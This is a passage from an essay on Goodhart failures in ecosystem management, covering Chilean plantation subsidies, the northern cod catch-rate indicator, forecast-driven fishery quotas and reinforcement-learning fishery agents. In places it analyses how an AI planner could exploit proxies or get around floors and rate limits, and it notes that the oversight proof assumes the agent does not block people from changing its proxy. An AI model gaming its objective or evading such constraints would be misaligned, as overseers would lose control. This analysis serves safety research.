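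The loss in this example is limited because the number of species cannot fall below zero. The theorem allows unlimited losses if the omitted attribute can fall without limit. If the managers valued a species only as much as a unit of carbon, the land would be worth 100 both before any planting and after complete planting, even though all the species would still be gone.

In an ecosystem, what the objective rewards and what it leaves out do not always compete for resources. If native forest stored more carbon than a plantation, a planner rewarded for storing carbon would keep the native forest and the species in it.

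### Tree-planting subsidies in Chile

Chile is a real-world example of a policy that rewarded tree planting where plantations and native forest competed for the same land. From 1974 to 2012, a law called DL 701 paid 75% of the cost of planting trees. Between 1986 and 2011, plantations expanded by 1.27 million hectares, while native forest shrank by about 260,000 hectares, or 13%.

Most of that expansion would have happened without the subsidy, because plantations were profitable. To isolate the subsidy's effect, researchers fitted a statistical model to satellite maps of land use and simulated the same period with and without it. They also simulated a subsidy that strictly excluded land under native forest. The table shows the effect of each version compared with no subsidy.

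| Effect by 2011 | Subsidy as it operated | Native forest strictly excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plantations | +41,500 ha | +29,300 ha |
| Native forest | −12,200 ha | −1,700 ha |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground | −46,000 t (±87,000) | +573,000 t (±84,000) |
| Index of plant species richness | −0.0016 SD | −0.0004 SD |

The subsidy increased total tree cover by about 29,000 hectares but reduced native forest and plant diversity, and it brought no detectable gain in carbon. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the effect was small, with the subsidy accounting for about 3% of the plantation growth and 5% of the loss of native forest. Landowners were also far from fully optimizing, since most of the native forest was still standing in 2011. The estimates come from simulations based on observed land use, and they assume that landowners respond to a subsidy as they would to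 any equal rise in profits.

The law placed some restrictions on subsidies for land that had been native forest, but officials enforced them weakly. Some forestry companies and landowners got around them by first converting native forest to another use, such as farmland. This is adversarial Goodhart, and wanting to plant more trees is enough to motivate it.

Carbon would have been a better proxy than tree cover in some regions of Chile but not in others. In the temperate rainforests of Los Ríos in the south, native forest averages 146 tonnes of above-ground carbon per hectare, compared with 37 in nearby plantations, so a reward for stored carbon would have protected the native forest. In parts of central Chile, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the natural forest, and the same reward would have favoured replacing the forest with plantations.

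### Species richness as a substitute goal

An obvious correction is to add the number of species to the objective. The index in the Chilean simulations estimates how many plant species a typical site would contain, compared with native forest, by averaging the richness of each land cover, weighted by area. The index works for judging a subsidy, but it could fail as a target.

Suppose that half of a region is forest with the same 50 plant species at every site, and the other half is heath with 15 species that grow nowhere else. The average site has 32.5 species, and the region has 65. If a planner converts all the heath to forest, the average rises to 50, but the region loses the 15 heath species and is left with 50.

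Counting species across the whole region would prevent this mistake but allow others. The count stays the same if a common weed replaces a rare orchid, or if an animal population falls from 10,000 to ten. It also doesn't measure whether the remaining species still pollinate crops or filter water. The number of species is an incomplete proxy, and a planner that maximizes it can sacrifice whatever it omits.

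### Adding attributes, setting floors and slowing down

Adding attributes helps only with those that the designers think of, can measure, and weight roughly correctly. In the forest example, adding species at their true value solves the whole problem because it completes the objective. In a real ecosystem, some attributes will still be missing, and the theorem applies to any incomplete list, however long. Greater search power makes the planner more likely to find trades at the expense of the missing attributes, and greater reach lets it carry out more of them, so this remedy weakens as both grow.

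A floor, such as a minimum area of native forest, works differently, because the planner may not go below it however much the proxy would gain. The rule that kept the Malawi agent from converting wetlands was a floor of this kind, and the agent could not break it by searching harder within the permitted actions. But a planner that searches well will go all the way down to the floor if that raises the proxy. In the example, a floor of 40 hectares of native forest would keep the outcome close to its best, while a floor of 10 would leave it barely better than at the start. The designers therefore need to know roughly where serious damage begins.

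A planner with greater reach can get around a floor without violating it. The Malawi agent could not convert a wetland, but in the original version it could surround one with farms and houses whose runoff could damage it. A ban on conversion therefore protects a wetland less as the planner controls more of the land around it. A loosely worded floor also fails when the planner searches harder, since it could meet a minimum area of "forest" entirely with plantations.

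Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a stricter rule under which the agent must keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. They acknowledge that it is difficult to require an agent to leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. In an ecosystem it may be impossible, because almost any change in land use affects something nobody is measuring.

At each review, people put into the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the forest example, that is carbon until about 60 hectares are planted, and native species after that. If the agent makes small enough changes between reviews, every step is provably an improvement.

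The proof assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted attribute further than the gain in the proxy requires. Without this assumption, the agent could do great damage for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes that people can judge the current state and that the agent doesn't prevent them from changing the proxy.

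Slow change makes each loss small and therefore hard to notice. If the planner in the example plants five hectares a year, going from 60 to 65 hectares eliminates fewer than three species and lowers the total value by only about 0.2. A survey that misses a few species would not show that planting should stop. Limiting the change per period without changing the proxy only delays the same final state.

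The limit also has to cover everything the planner does between reviews. The Malawi agent could move only five hectares per action, but it could take 500 actions in a run. If a manager allowed five hectares a year in each of 1,000 forests, a planner that managed all of them could still change 5,000 hectares before the next survey. A limit based on area has a different problem when the planner searches harder, because the planner uses the permitted five hectares on the sites with the most carbon to gain. One of those might be a wet valley with the only population of some plant.

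## Northern cod: a stock indicator that failed as fleets kept finding the fish

The planner in the Lake Malawi study had a map showing what covered every hectare. Fisheries managers have no such map of the fish, so they often judge a stock by how easily boats catch it. Canadian scientists did this for northern cod, which live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. The fishery was once among the world's largest, and its catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Trawlers kept making good catches during much of the stock's decline, but the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in July 1992.

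### What a catch rate measures

Catch per unit effort is the amount of fish caught divided by the effort spent catching it, for example tonnes per hour of trawling. Its use as a measure of abundance rests on a simple equation:

catch rate = *qN*.

*N* is the number of fish in the stock, and *q*, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. If *q* stays constant, then when catch per unit effort halves, the stock has halved. Fleets already record their catches, so the data are plentiful. In *The influence of forage fish abundance on the aggregation*, Richardson, Palmer and Smith describe catch per unit effort as among the most widely available measurements in fisheries science and among the hardest to interpret.

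Stock assessors could reconstruct the size of an old generation of cod by adding up everything the fleets had caught from it and allowing for natural deaths. This does not work for generations that are still in the sea, so the assessors needed an outside index, either the trawlers' catch rate or research survey results, and adjusted their estimates of recent years to fit it.

The stock indicator was based on catch rates, which from 1980 were corrected by a statistical model for differences in vessels, gear, season and fishing area. But the areas were very large. If a trawler moved from sparse fish to a dense shoal within the same area, its catch rate rose, and the model had no term to remove the increase.

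### The crowd off Newfoundland

Rose and Kulka (1999) reported in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* that by spring 1990, about 450,000 tonnes of cod had gathered within 7,000 square kilometres, at four times the density of the 1980s. Abundance then fell fivefold while catch rates in that area rose. They concluded that the high catch rates contributed to overestimates of the stock and to inflated quotas.

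Research tows show how this could happen. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (Hutchings, 1996) sorts tows from 1981 to 1992 by the weight of cod they caught. Tows with less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% of the total, and tows with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of tows still caught more than 500 kg until 1992, after which such tows disappeared. Hutchings's explanation was that cod from the sparser surrounding waters kept replenishing a small, constant number of dense groups.

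Suppose tows in these three classes averaged 20, 250 and 800 kg throughout the period. A randomly placed tow would have caught about 82 kg in 1981 and 36 kg in 1992. A skipper who could always find a dense group would have caught 800 kg in both years, even without becoming more skilled, and would have noticed no decline until the last dense groups were gone.

### Crowding and skill in one equation

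A common way to represent crowding is to raise *N* to a power below one. With an illustrative power of 0.2, the equation becomes

catch rate = *qN*^0.2.

The table shows how the catch rate changes when the stock falls fivefold over ten years. In the rows with improving fleets, *q* grows by 3% a year, or 34% over the decade.

| Relation between catch rate and stock | Fleet's efficiency | Change in catch rate |
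| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | Constant | −80% |
| Proportional | Improving | −73% |
| Power of 0.2 | Constant | −28% |
| Power of 0.2 | Improving | −2.6% |

In this example, crowding hides most of the stock's decline. Improving efficiency alone barely hides it, but combined with crowding it hides almost all of the rest. If efficiency grew by more than about 3.3% a year, the catch rate would rise while the stock fell.

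The result depends heavily on the power. Hutchings and Myers estimated in 1994 that the catch rate for northern cod varied roughly as the 0.4 to 0.5 power of stock size. At a power of 0.5, the catch rate would drop by 40% even with the improving fleet, and a manager would probably notice.

Knowing the right power would not be enough to estimate the stock reliably. To recover *N* when the power is 0.2, an assessor has to raise the catch rate to the fifth power, which magnifies any measurement error. A catch rate measured 10% too high gives a stock estimate 61% too high. The assessor would also have to know how fast *q* was growing.

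Richardson and colleagues point out that when only crowding of this kind is at work, a rising catch rate implies that the stock has grown at least as much. That rule failed for northern cod, so something besides crowding must also have raised *q*. It could have been better fishing or a change in the behaviour of the fish, and the catch rates alone are not enough to tell which.

The evidence for a change in the fleet is weaker than the evidence for the change in the fish. The Canadian fleet was new to these offshore grounds in the late 1970s, and the assessors later discarded its data for 1978 to 1982 partly because they thought the fleet was still learning. Hutchings and Myers also pointed to echo sounders and better navigation aids in the inshore fishery. But Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, found little sign of learning when they compared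 the offshore catch rates with later estimates of the stock. Catch rates were roughly proportional to those estimates from 1978 until about 1988. They were clearly higher than that relationship would predict only in 1989 and 1990, which fits either increased fishing power or cod packed into a small area.

### Why the cod crowded together

Hutchings attributed the collapse to fishing alone, arguing that trawlers removed the cod from one area after another, beginning in the north, and that the fish did not move south. As the stock shrank, the remaining dense groups became easier to catch, so the same fishing effort killed a growing share of the stock.

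Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argued that the fish had moved south. The water was close to the coldest on record in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, were declining and moving south. Cod distribution also changed in places where nobody was fishing. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s had as many vertebrae as northern cod and produced as much of the natural antifreeze that protects fish in icy water. These findings are hard to explain if the northern fish had died where they lived.

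The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Rose and colleagues also attributed the severe decline to decades of overfishing. They suggested that long-term effects of fishing on cod behaviour had contributed to the cod's shift south, and thought this shift made the remaining fish more vulnerable to the fleets already there.

A later case shows that food can concentrate cod in this way. In the Gulf of Maine, sand lance, a small fish, became more abundant from 2006. Cod gathered on Stellwagen Bank to eat them, and the boats followed. One square of 260 km², about 0.5% of the stock's area, supplied 12% of landings in 2005 and 45% in 2010, according to Richardson and colleagues. Landings per unit of effort rose. A 2011 assessment found that the stock was overfished and had recovered little. Critics objected that cod had become easier to catch and that the assessors should have used the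 catch rates.

### What the research surveys showed

A research vessel can avoid the fleet's bias by towing a standard net at randomly chosen positions, including places where nobody expects fish. Canada had surveyed northern cod this way since 1978. Crowding makes the average of such tows noisier but does not bias it, as long as the survey covers the whole stock. In the example with 800 kg tows, the 1.5% of tows that hit a dense group supply a third of the total catch in 1992, so the average depends heavily on how many tows happen to hit one.

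Hutchings and Myers pointed out that the fishery data implied the stock had tripled between 1978 and 1988, while the surveys suggested little change. Both were probably wrong about part of that period. Later estimates that Murphy and Shelton cite show the population growing by a factor of 1.6 between 1980 and 1985.

The surveys also produced serious errors. An unusually high reading in 1986 inflated the population estimate in the 1987 assessment, even though the trawlers' catch rate had barely changed that year. Shortly before the closure, the surveys showed strong generations born in 1986 and 1987, which then disappeared from the data when the fish were five and six years old. Murphy and Shelton consider this the main reason for the final overestimates and say the high catch rates contributed "to some extent". The catch-rate index dropped steeply in 1991.

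Researchers still disagreed about whether those young fish had ever been as numerous as the surveys suggested. One statistical model put the stock in 1991 about 75% below its 1985 level, while the 1991 assessment showed it roughly stable. Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, noted that the model's result requires the survey's catchability to have tripled between 1987 and 1991. They thought this implausible for a survey with standard gear and methods, and found that catches in coastal traps agreed better with the assessment.

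If the surveys were right, many cod died suddenly in the early 1990s. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, traced that conclusion to an assumption that errors in the survey's counts of different ages were independent. If the survey had instead overcounted cod of every age in the same years, the later drop in its counts would look like mass death even if the missing fish had never existed.

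The current official model's estimates suggest a sudden loss. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Without fishing, about 67% of fish survive a year at a rate of 0.4, compared with only 8% at 2.5. In the same model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s. The department says it doesn't fully understand what drives the large changes in natural mortality.

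### How much harm the indicator did

The history of the northern cod assessments only partly supports the standard account, in which the stock collapsed because managers relied on catch rates from fishing boats. Catch rates had the most influence in the early 1980s, and the 1983 assessment calibrated its estimates with them alone. The assessors were then combining records from the foreign fleets that had fished before Canada extended its offshore jurisdiction in 1977 with records from the Canadian fleet that replaced them. The two fleets differed in catchability, the share of the stock caught per unit of fishing effort. When the assessors began averaging in the surveys in 1984 and dropped the older catch rates in 1985, their estimates of the stock fell sharply.

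By the time catch rates and stock size clearly diverged in 1989, the surveys carried much more weight. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the historical stock from survey data alone. He found that catch rates had led to overestimates in some years, but no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Shelton and Murphy worked for the department responsible for the assessments, so they had a stake in the question, but their year-by-year account is more specific than the standard lesson. The indicator did fail between 1988 and 1990, when it rose as the stock declined, but it remains uncertain how much of the cod loss that failure caused.

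### Which Goodhart failure, and how far it applies to AI

The failure is extremal in that a relation that had held for about ten years broke down once the stock entered a new state. Data up to 1988 would have given little warning. Fishing helped push the stock into that state, but if Rose and colleagues are right, so did cold water and scarce prey, and a change in climate can break an indicator without anyone optimizing anything.

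The failure is causal in that better searching raises the catch rate without adding fish to the sea. This part of the failure gets worse as the searcher's knowledge improves. A fleet that knew exactly where the cod were would have the highest catch rates, and those rates would be the least informative index of the stock. Similarly, the optimizer that knew where the frogs were could place its recorders beside them.

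The comparison with an AI optimizer is weak in several ways. The skippers wanted fish to sell, and nobody rewarded them for making the stock look healthy. Different people fished and assessed the stock, whereas an ecosystem optimizer might do both. The fleet searched for places to fish rather than comparing management plans. There was no second, less skilled fleet fishing the same cod, so the case cannot show how much the indicator worsens as search power grows. The randomly placed survey tows come closest to a comparison without search, but they used different gear and had their own errors.

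The case applies most closely to a system that learns about an ecosystem from the results of its own choices. Software that sent boats to the most promising grounds and estimated the stock from their catches would reproduce the fleet's bias, even if its records were accurate. It could reduce the bias by sending some boats to random positions, but many of them would catch little.

### The stock in 2026

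Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. The current assessment uses research surveys, an inshore sentinel survey and other data, but no commercial catch rates. It estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000. This is 2.3 times the limit below which the department classes the stock as critical. The department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", which begins at twice that limit.

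Both lines are fixed shares of the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the department has revised its estimate of that biomass downward. It acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve more between assessments than the amount of fish alone would justify. *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), a statement from the conservation group Oceana Canada, goes further and denies that the new status reflects a meaningful increase in cod. That is hard to reconcile with the department's estimates of the stock, which rose by 60% between 2024 and 2026, though their margins of error are wide.

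The quota has grown faster than the stock. It rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced 59,000 tonnes for 2026, with a total harvest rate of 12%. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts all removals, including foreign and recreational catches, at more than 65,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada projects that if about 64,000 tonnes are removed each year, there is a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 60% chance that it will still be in the healthy zone.

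## Fishing quotas: why a better forecast can give a worse decision

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) used simulated fisheries to show that setting quotas with the model that has best predicted a stock can be a mistake. In its first example, a manager sets fixed levels of fishing for herring and for striped bass, which eat herring, and also wants to sustain the cormorants that compete with the bass for food. One model forecast the bass and cormorants accurately, but managing by it led to steady declines and 38% of the best possible result. A cruder model, which left out the link between bass and herring, forecast the bass and cormorants much less accurately but led to a nearly optimal result.

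His second example has a single species and is simple enough to show the cause.

### One stock and two candidate models

Each year the manager counts the fish, sets a quota and leaves the remaining fish to reproduce. The goal is the largest total catch over time, with a catch next year worth 1% less than the same catch today. If *Y* is the stock left after fishing, its average growth before the next season is

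true process: 0.002*Y*⁴(1 − *Y*/10)

optimistic model: 2*Y*(1 − *Y*/16)

moderate model: 0.5*Y*(1 − *Y*/10).

The equations come from an earlier manuscript of *The Forecast Trap* (2021), which numbers the models instead of naming them. The manager does not know the true process and has only the two models. Both use the logistic growth curve, which is standard in fisheries science. Good and bad years add random noise. The table gives the average growth at different stock levels *Y*. The manager could catch that amount every year and keep the stock at the same level.

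| Stock left after fishing | True growth | Optimistic model | Moderate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 7.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.31 | 7.88 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 7.88 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 7.50 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.88 | 1.25 |

For each model, Boettiger calculated the policy that would be optimal if the model were true. He used dynamic programming, which finds the best quota for every possible stock size, so poor planning could not explain a poor outcome. In a fishery like this one, the best policy is constant escapement, which means leaving the same amount of fish every year and catching the rest. Apart from a tiny adjustment for the 1% discount, the best amount to leave is the one at which the stock grows fastest.

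The optimistic model overestimates peak growth about fivefold, but it correctly places the peak at a stock of 8. The moderate model places it at a stock of 5. A manager who follows the optimistic model therefore catches about 1.64 a year, while one who follows the moderate model catches about 0.63 and keeps a smaller stock in the sea.

### How the manager settles on the worse model

Boettiger scored each model's forecasts in 100 simulations of 100 years each, both with and without fishing. The score penalises forecasts that miss the observed stock, more heavily if they gave a narrow range, and also penalises vague forecasts. The moderate model scored best by a wide margin in both settings.

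The table shows why. If the manager leaves a stock of 8, the next year's stock is about 9.6. The moderate model predicts 8.8, and the optimistic model predicts 16. If the stock is 10 and nobody fishes, it stays at about 10. The moderate model predicts this, but the optimistic model predicts 17.5.

Boettiger then let the manager learn through adaptive management, in which a manager compares the result of each decision with what several models predicted and gives more weight to the models that did well. The manager started out 99% sure of the optimistic model. After one year of observations, the manager was almost certain of the moderate model, and the following years strengthened that belief. Stocks and catches both fell below those of a manager who kept the original belief.

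Boettiger finds that, with two models to choose from, a manager who learned earned 58% less than one who used the optimistic model alone. With 42 logistic models with different parameters, the loss was 32%. The earlier manuscript reports a loss of 69% for the case with two models. It is therefore more certain that learning reduced earnings than by how much.

According to Boettiger, the manager would see little sign of a mistake, because catches and stocks keep matching the predictions. This seems too strong when there are only two models. A manager who leaves a stock of 5 expects a yearly surplus of 1.25 and gets 0.63. Noise could hide that shortfall in any one year, but the error is always in the same direction, so a manager who averaged several years would notice it.

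With more candidate models, even this clue can disappear. A logistic model with a growth rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5 predicts a surplus of exactly 0.625 when the manager leaves 5, and it also recommends leaving 5. If the manager used this model, every forecast would be right on average, and the manager would conclude that the fishery is naturally unproductive, when overfishing has made it so.

### Two conditions, and why this is not over-fitting

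The 2021 manuscript gives two conditions that make the trap possible but not inevitable. The true process must be missing from the candidate models, and some other process must share its optimal policy. Here, any growth curve that peaks at 8 leads to the same policy, even if the rest of the curve is wrong.

The moderate model was not over-fitted, because it did well on observations made after its forecasts. An over-fitted model has adapted to the random noise in old data and predicts new data badly. The scoring method was also sound, since no forecast can score better than the true process on average. If the true process had been a candidate, it would have scored best and led to the right quota. But this guarantee covers only the true process, so when every candidate is wrong, the one with the best score need not lead to the best policy.

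Forecast skill is therefore a proxy for the quality of decisions. The two often go together, as Boettiger accepts, but here the model with the better forecast score gives the worse quota. This happens because the score counts every error in the predicted stock, while the quota depends only on where growth peaks. The optimistic model scored worse because of errors that did not affect the quota, while the error that did affect it lowered the moderate model's score only slightly. The failure is closer to causal Goodhart, since improving the forecast does not by itself improve the decision. It is not regressional Goodhart, because averaging over more years of data would only make the manager surer of the wrong model. Kiaer (2021) proposes assessing forecasts of the number of young fish entering a stock separately for predictive skill and for economic value to the decision-maker.

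Boettiger built the examples to show that the trap exists, and says that no collection of such examples could establish how common it is. It is hard to see why a real manager would start out 99% sure of a model that predicts a stock of 16 when the stock turns out to be 9.6. He responds that the match between a wrong model and the right policy is less of a coincidence than it looks, because real managers can choose only from simple policies, and many models share the same best simple policy. He expects the trap to be more likely in complex ecosystems where managers can observe only some of the species.

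Real adaptive management also works with few candidates. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three American cases. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting rules since 1995, but its population model leaves out climate change, which is beginning to limit the method. Proposals for managing horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, where migrating shorebirds declined steeply after crab harvests increased, compare only two models. On the Tallapoosa River, researchers trying to reconcile a hydropower dam with the river's wildlife reduced the system to three states and four patterns of water flow.

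### The case for stronger optimizers

Widening the set of models is one way out of the trap. Going from two models to 42 reduced the loss, and Boettiger notes that in this example a flexible statistical model that can represent the true growth curve would avoid the trap, given enough data from enough different stock sizes. But he doubts that any model is flexible enough to represent a real ecosystem.

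Another option is model-free RL, in which the agent learns which quotas earn high rewards without predicting the fish stock. Three studies of this approach, all co-authored by Boettiger, provide evidence that a stronger optimizer can manage fish better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) first tests an agent on a single-species fishery whose optimal policy is known. Over 100 simulations, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, and it left slightly more fish in the sea than the optimal policy would have. This shows that the agent can learn the right answer, but it could not have done better than the existing method.

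Their other test had no known optimum. An ecosystem is slowly approaching a tipping point, beyond which it collapses to a much poorer state. Environmental stress, measured in arbitrary units, starts at 0.19. The ecosystem collapses at about 0.215 and recovers by itself only if stress falls to 0.165. Each year the manager can pay to reduce the stress, and doubling the reduction quadruples the cost. The baseline was a fixed rule that spent just enough to cancel each year's deterioration. This left the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that random fluctuations eventually made it collapse in most simulations. The agent spent more at first, moved the ecosystem farther from the tipping point and was ahead of the rule by about the 200th time step. When an ecosystem collapsed, the agent usually paid to restore it, and it gave up on only three of 100.

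The fixed rule was a weak baseline because it spent the same amount whatever happened. A simple rule that spent more when the ecosystem deteriorated might have closed much of the gap.

*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) used stronger baselines to test whether an approximate solution to a realistic model is better than an exact solution to a simplified one. The researchers compared their agent with constant escapement and with constant mortality, which means catching the same share of the stock every year. They tuned both rules on the simulators used to train the agent. Each run lasted 200 years, or ended early with a penalty if a species fell to roughly 5–10% of its natural level.

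| Simulated fishery | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One species, close to a tipping point | The agent matched constant escapement, and both beat constant mortality |
| Three species, fishing for one | All three performed about equally well |
| Three species, fishing for two | The agent did best and constant escapement worst |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | The agent did best and constant escapement worst |

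In the last fishery, many runs under the two simple rules ended early in a near-extinction, but few did under the agent. Constant mortality could also avoid most of these crashes if the manager caught less than the most profitable share, but this reduced the catch substantially. The agent avoided this trade-off by fishing less when the predator, which nobody fished, became scarce. Constant escapement is the best or nearly the best rule for a single species, so the result suggests that a perfect solution to an oversimplified model can be worse than a rough solution to a better model.

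The single-species agent also learned to fish heavily at some very low stock levels, which its designers had not intended. The researchers think it learned this early in training, when a crash often seemed unavoidable and catching the last fish earned more reward than sparing them. Crashes soon became so rare that the agent had little further experience to correct this behavior.

### Trophy walleye

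The third study shows most clearly where the extra power helps. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025, first published in 2024) simulates walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. The model has 20 age groups. Each year there is a 2.5% chance that 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish join the stock. The manager sees only survey estimates, with errors of about 10%.

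The researchers compared two RL agents with three simpler rules. The first rule catches a constant share of the fish. The other two are versions of the Canadian government's precautionary rule, one with its default settings and one with settings tuned by computer. Both reduce the catch as the stock shrinks and stop fishing below a set level. One agent saw only the estimated weight of the stock, while the other also saw the average weight of a fish. The table shows the average score for each of three goals over 500 simulations of 1,000 years.

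| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary, default | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| RL, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| RL, stock and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

RL did no better than the best simple rule when the goal was total catch or steady catch. When only fish older than ten years counted, the agent that received the average weight as input scored about 32% more than the best alternative. After a very large generation appeared, this agent stopped fishing until those fish had grown, then caught as much as three quarters of the vulnerable fish in one burst.

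The agent that saw only the stock weight had no such advantage, so the extra search was of little use without the extra measurement. None of the simple rules in the study used the average fish weight, and a rule such as "wait until the average fish is heavy" might have captured part of the gain. The tuned precautionary rule also did worse on trophy fish than a constant share. Since a precautionary rule with its thresholds near zero is practically a constant share, the tuning had evidently missed a better setting.

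Researchers continue to test reinforcement learning on fishery problems with known answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven approaches on a single fish stock with logistic growth to see how much experience each needs to learn. This is a useful check on the algorithms, but it doesn't test the quality of the simulator.

### When the simulator is wrong

The name "model-free" is slightly misleading. The agent has no model of the fishery, but the simulator that trains it is a model that someone had to build from data. Montealegre-Mora's 2023 study states this and takes the simulator as given. If its builders choose it for its forecasting skill, the same problem returns, because an agent trained in the moderate model will learn to leave 5.

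The growth table shows what a harder search would do there. Suppose a planner starts with an unfished stock of 10 and tries leaving less and less. In the moderate simulator, the yearly catch rises until the planner leaves 5. In the real fishery, it rises until the planner leaves 8 and then falls by 62%. The last step, from 6 to 5, raises the simulated catch by 4% and lowers the real one by 40%. The real catch rises and then falls as in the reward-model experiments, with the fishery simulator as the proxy. A planner too weak to find the last few per cent of simulated catch would have caught more in the real fishery, but only because it approached 5 from above. A planner that approached from below and stopped at 4.5 would have caught less than one that reached 5.

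The main comparisons in all three RL studies were run in the same simulators the agents were trained in, so they cannot reveal this kind of failure. The 2023 study also tested stability by randomly varying the parameters of the most complex fishery, with a standard deviation of up to about 20%. The agent kept its lead over constant escapement, but the researchers trained a new agent and retuned the constant-escapement rule for every set of parameters. The test therefore shows that the advantage did not depend on one lucky choice of parameters, but not how an agent trained on the wrong parameters would perform. The researchers left the study of errors in the model itself for future work.

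Chapman and Xu's team warns that agents trained in a single environment rarely cope with even small departures from it, and can depend on details such as the units of measurement or the length of a run. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested their agent's policy on records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock declined markedly. The agent would have set quotas below the actual catch every year and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under these quotas, because the records show only the results of what the fleet actually did.

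The usual remedy is to train the agent in many different simulators, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think fisheries will probably need this. By a rough calculation, an agent that gave the optimistic and moderate models equal weight, and had to leave the same amount every year, would leave about 7.1. In the real fishery, it would catch 1.49 a year, 91% of the maximum, because one of its two simulators happens to have the right peak. If its designers discarded the simulators with poor forecasts before training, the agent would leave 5 again.

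### Accuracy about what a change would do

Choosing a quota means comparing the results of possible actions. Suppose the manager has been leaving 5 and considers leaving 8. Once the stock has grown, the change would give 1.01 more fish per year. The optimistic model predicts a gain of 1.13, although its forecasts of the stock itself are very poor. The moderate model predicts a loss of 0.45. The logistic model with a growth rate of 0.25, whose forecasts under present practice are perfect on average, predicts a loss of about 0.23. The optimistic model comes this close partly by luck, but it gets the sign right because its peak is in the right place.

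To protect against Goodhart failures, a model must therefore accurately predict the effects of new actions. Forecasts under current management are easier to check, because they can be tested every year, but they can be excellent even when the model is wrong about every alternative. Cod catch rates likewise tracked the stock for about a decade before the relation failed. An AI can become better at forecasting an ecosystem under its current management without becoming a more accurate optimizer.

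A manager usually has to try a new action to measure its effect. Boettiger suggests, for example, that a manager stuck with low stocks and poor catches could cut the quota as an experiment, even though none of the models recommends it. In his fishery, if the manager stopped fishing for three seasons, the stock would grow from about 5.6 to 9.4 by the fourth. The fleet would lose a modest amount of catch, about 1.9 units, and make up for it by the third season after reopening. Growth would also speed up as the stock passed 6, where both logistic models with a peak at 5 predict a slowdown. With exact counts and 5% noise, four years at each stock level would be enough to show that leaving 8 is better.

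Managers rarely do this. In all three American cases, they learned passively, by updating their models with the results of whatever policy seemed best at the time. Chapman and Xu's team notes a general preference for passive learning when the stakes are high, and Boettiger cautions that exploring is not always a good idea, even where it would reveal the trap. A fishery can usually recover from three years without fishing. But an experiment with heavier fishing, such as catching three quarters of the walleye at once, could do lasting damage if the simulator were wrong about how many young fish would replace them.

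## Removing a predator: effects that travel through a food web

The stock in Boettiger's second fishery had no predators or prey, so the manager could be wrong only about how it grew. In most ecosystems, an action aimed at one species also changes the species it eats, competes with or feeds. Conservation agencies face this problem when they remove invasive predators from islands. Their goal is the recovery of native wildlife, and the number of predators left is a convenient proxy because trappers can track it and the target is obviously zero. But the wildlife may not recover if the predators were also eating another species that harms it.

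### Macquarie Island after the cats

Macquarie Island covers about 12,800 hectares, roughly halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Cats arrived with sealers in the early nineteenth century, rabbits followed about 60 years later, and ship rats and mice came ashore by accident. The rabbits badly damaged the vegetation. In 1978 officials began releasing the Myxoma virus, which causes a deadly rabbit disease. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, the rabbit population fell from 130,000 to about 20,000, and the vegetation recovered substantially within eight to ten years.

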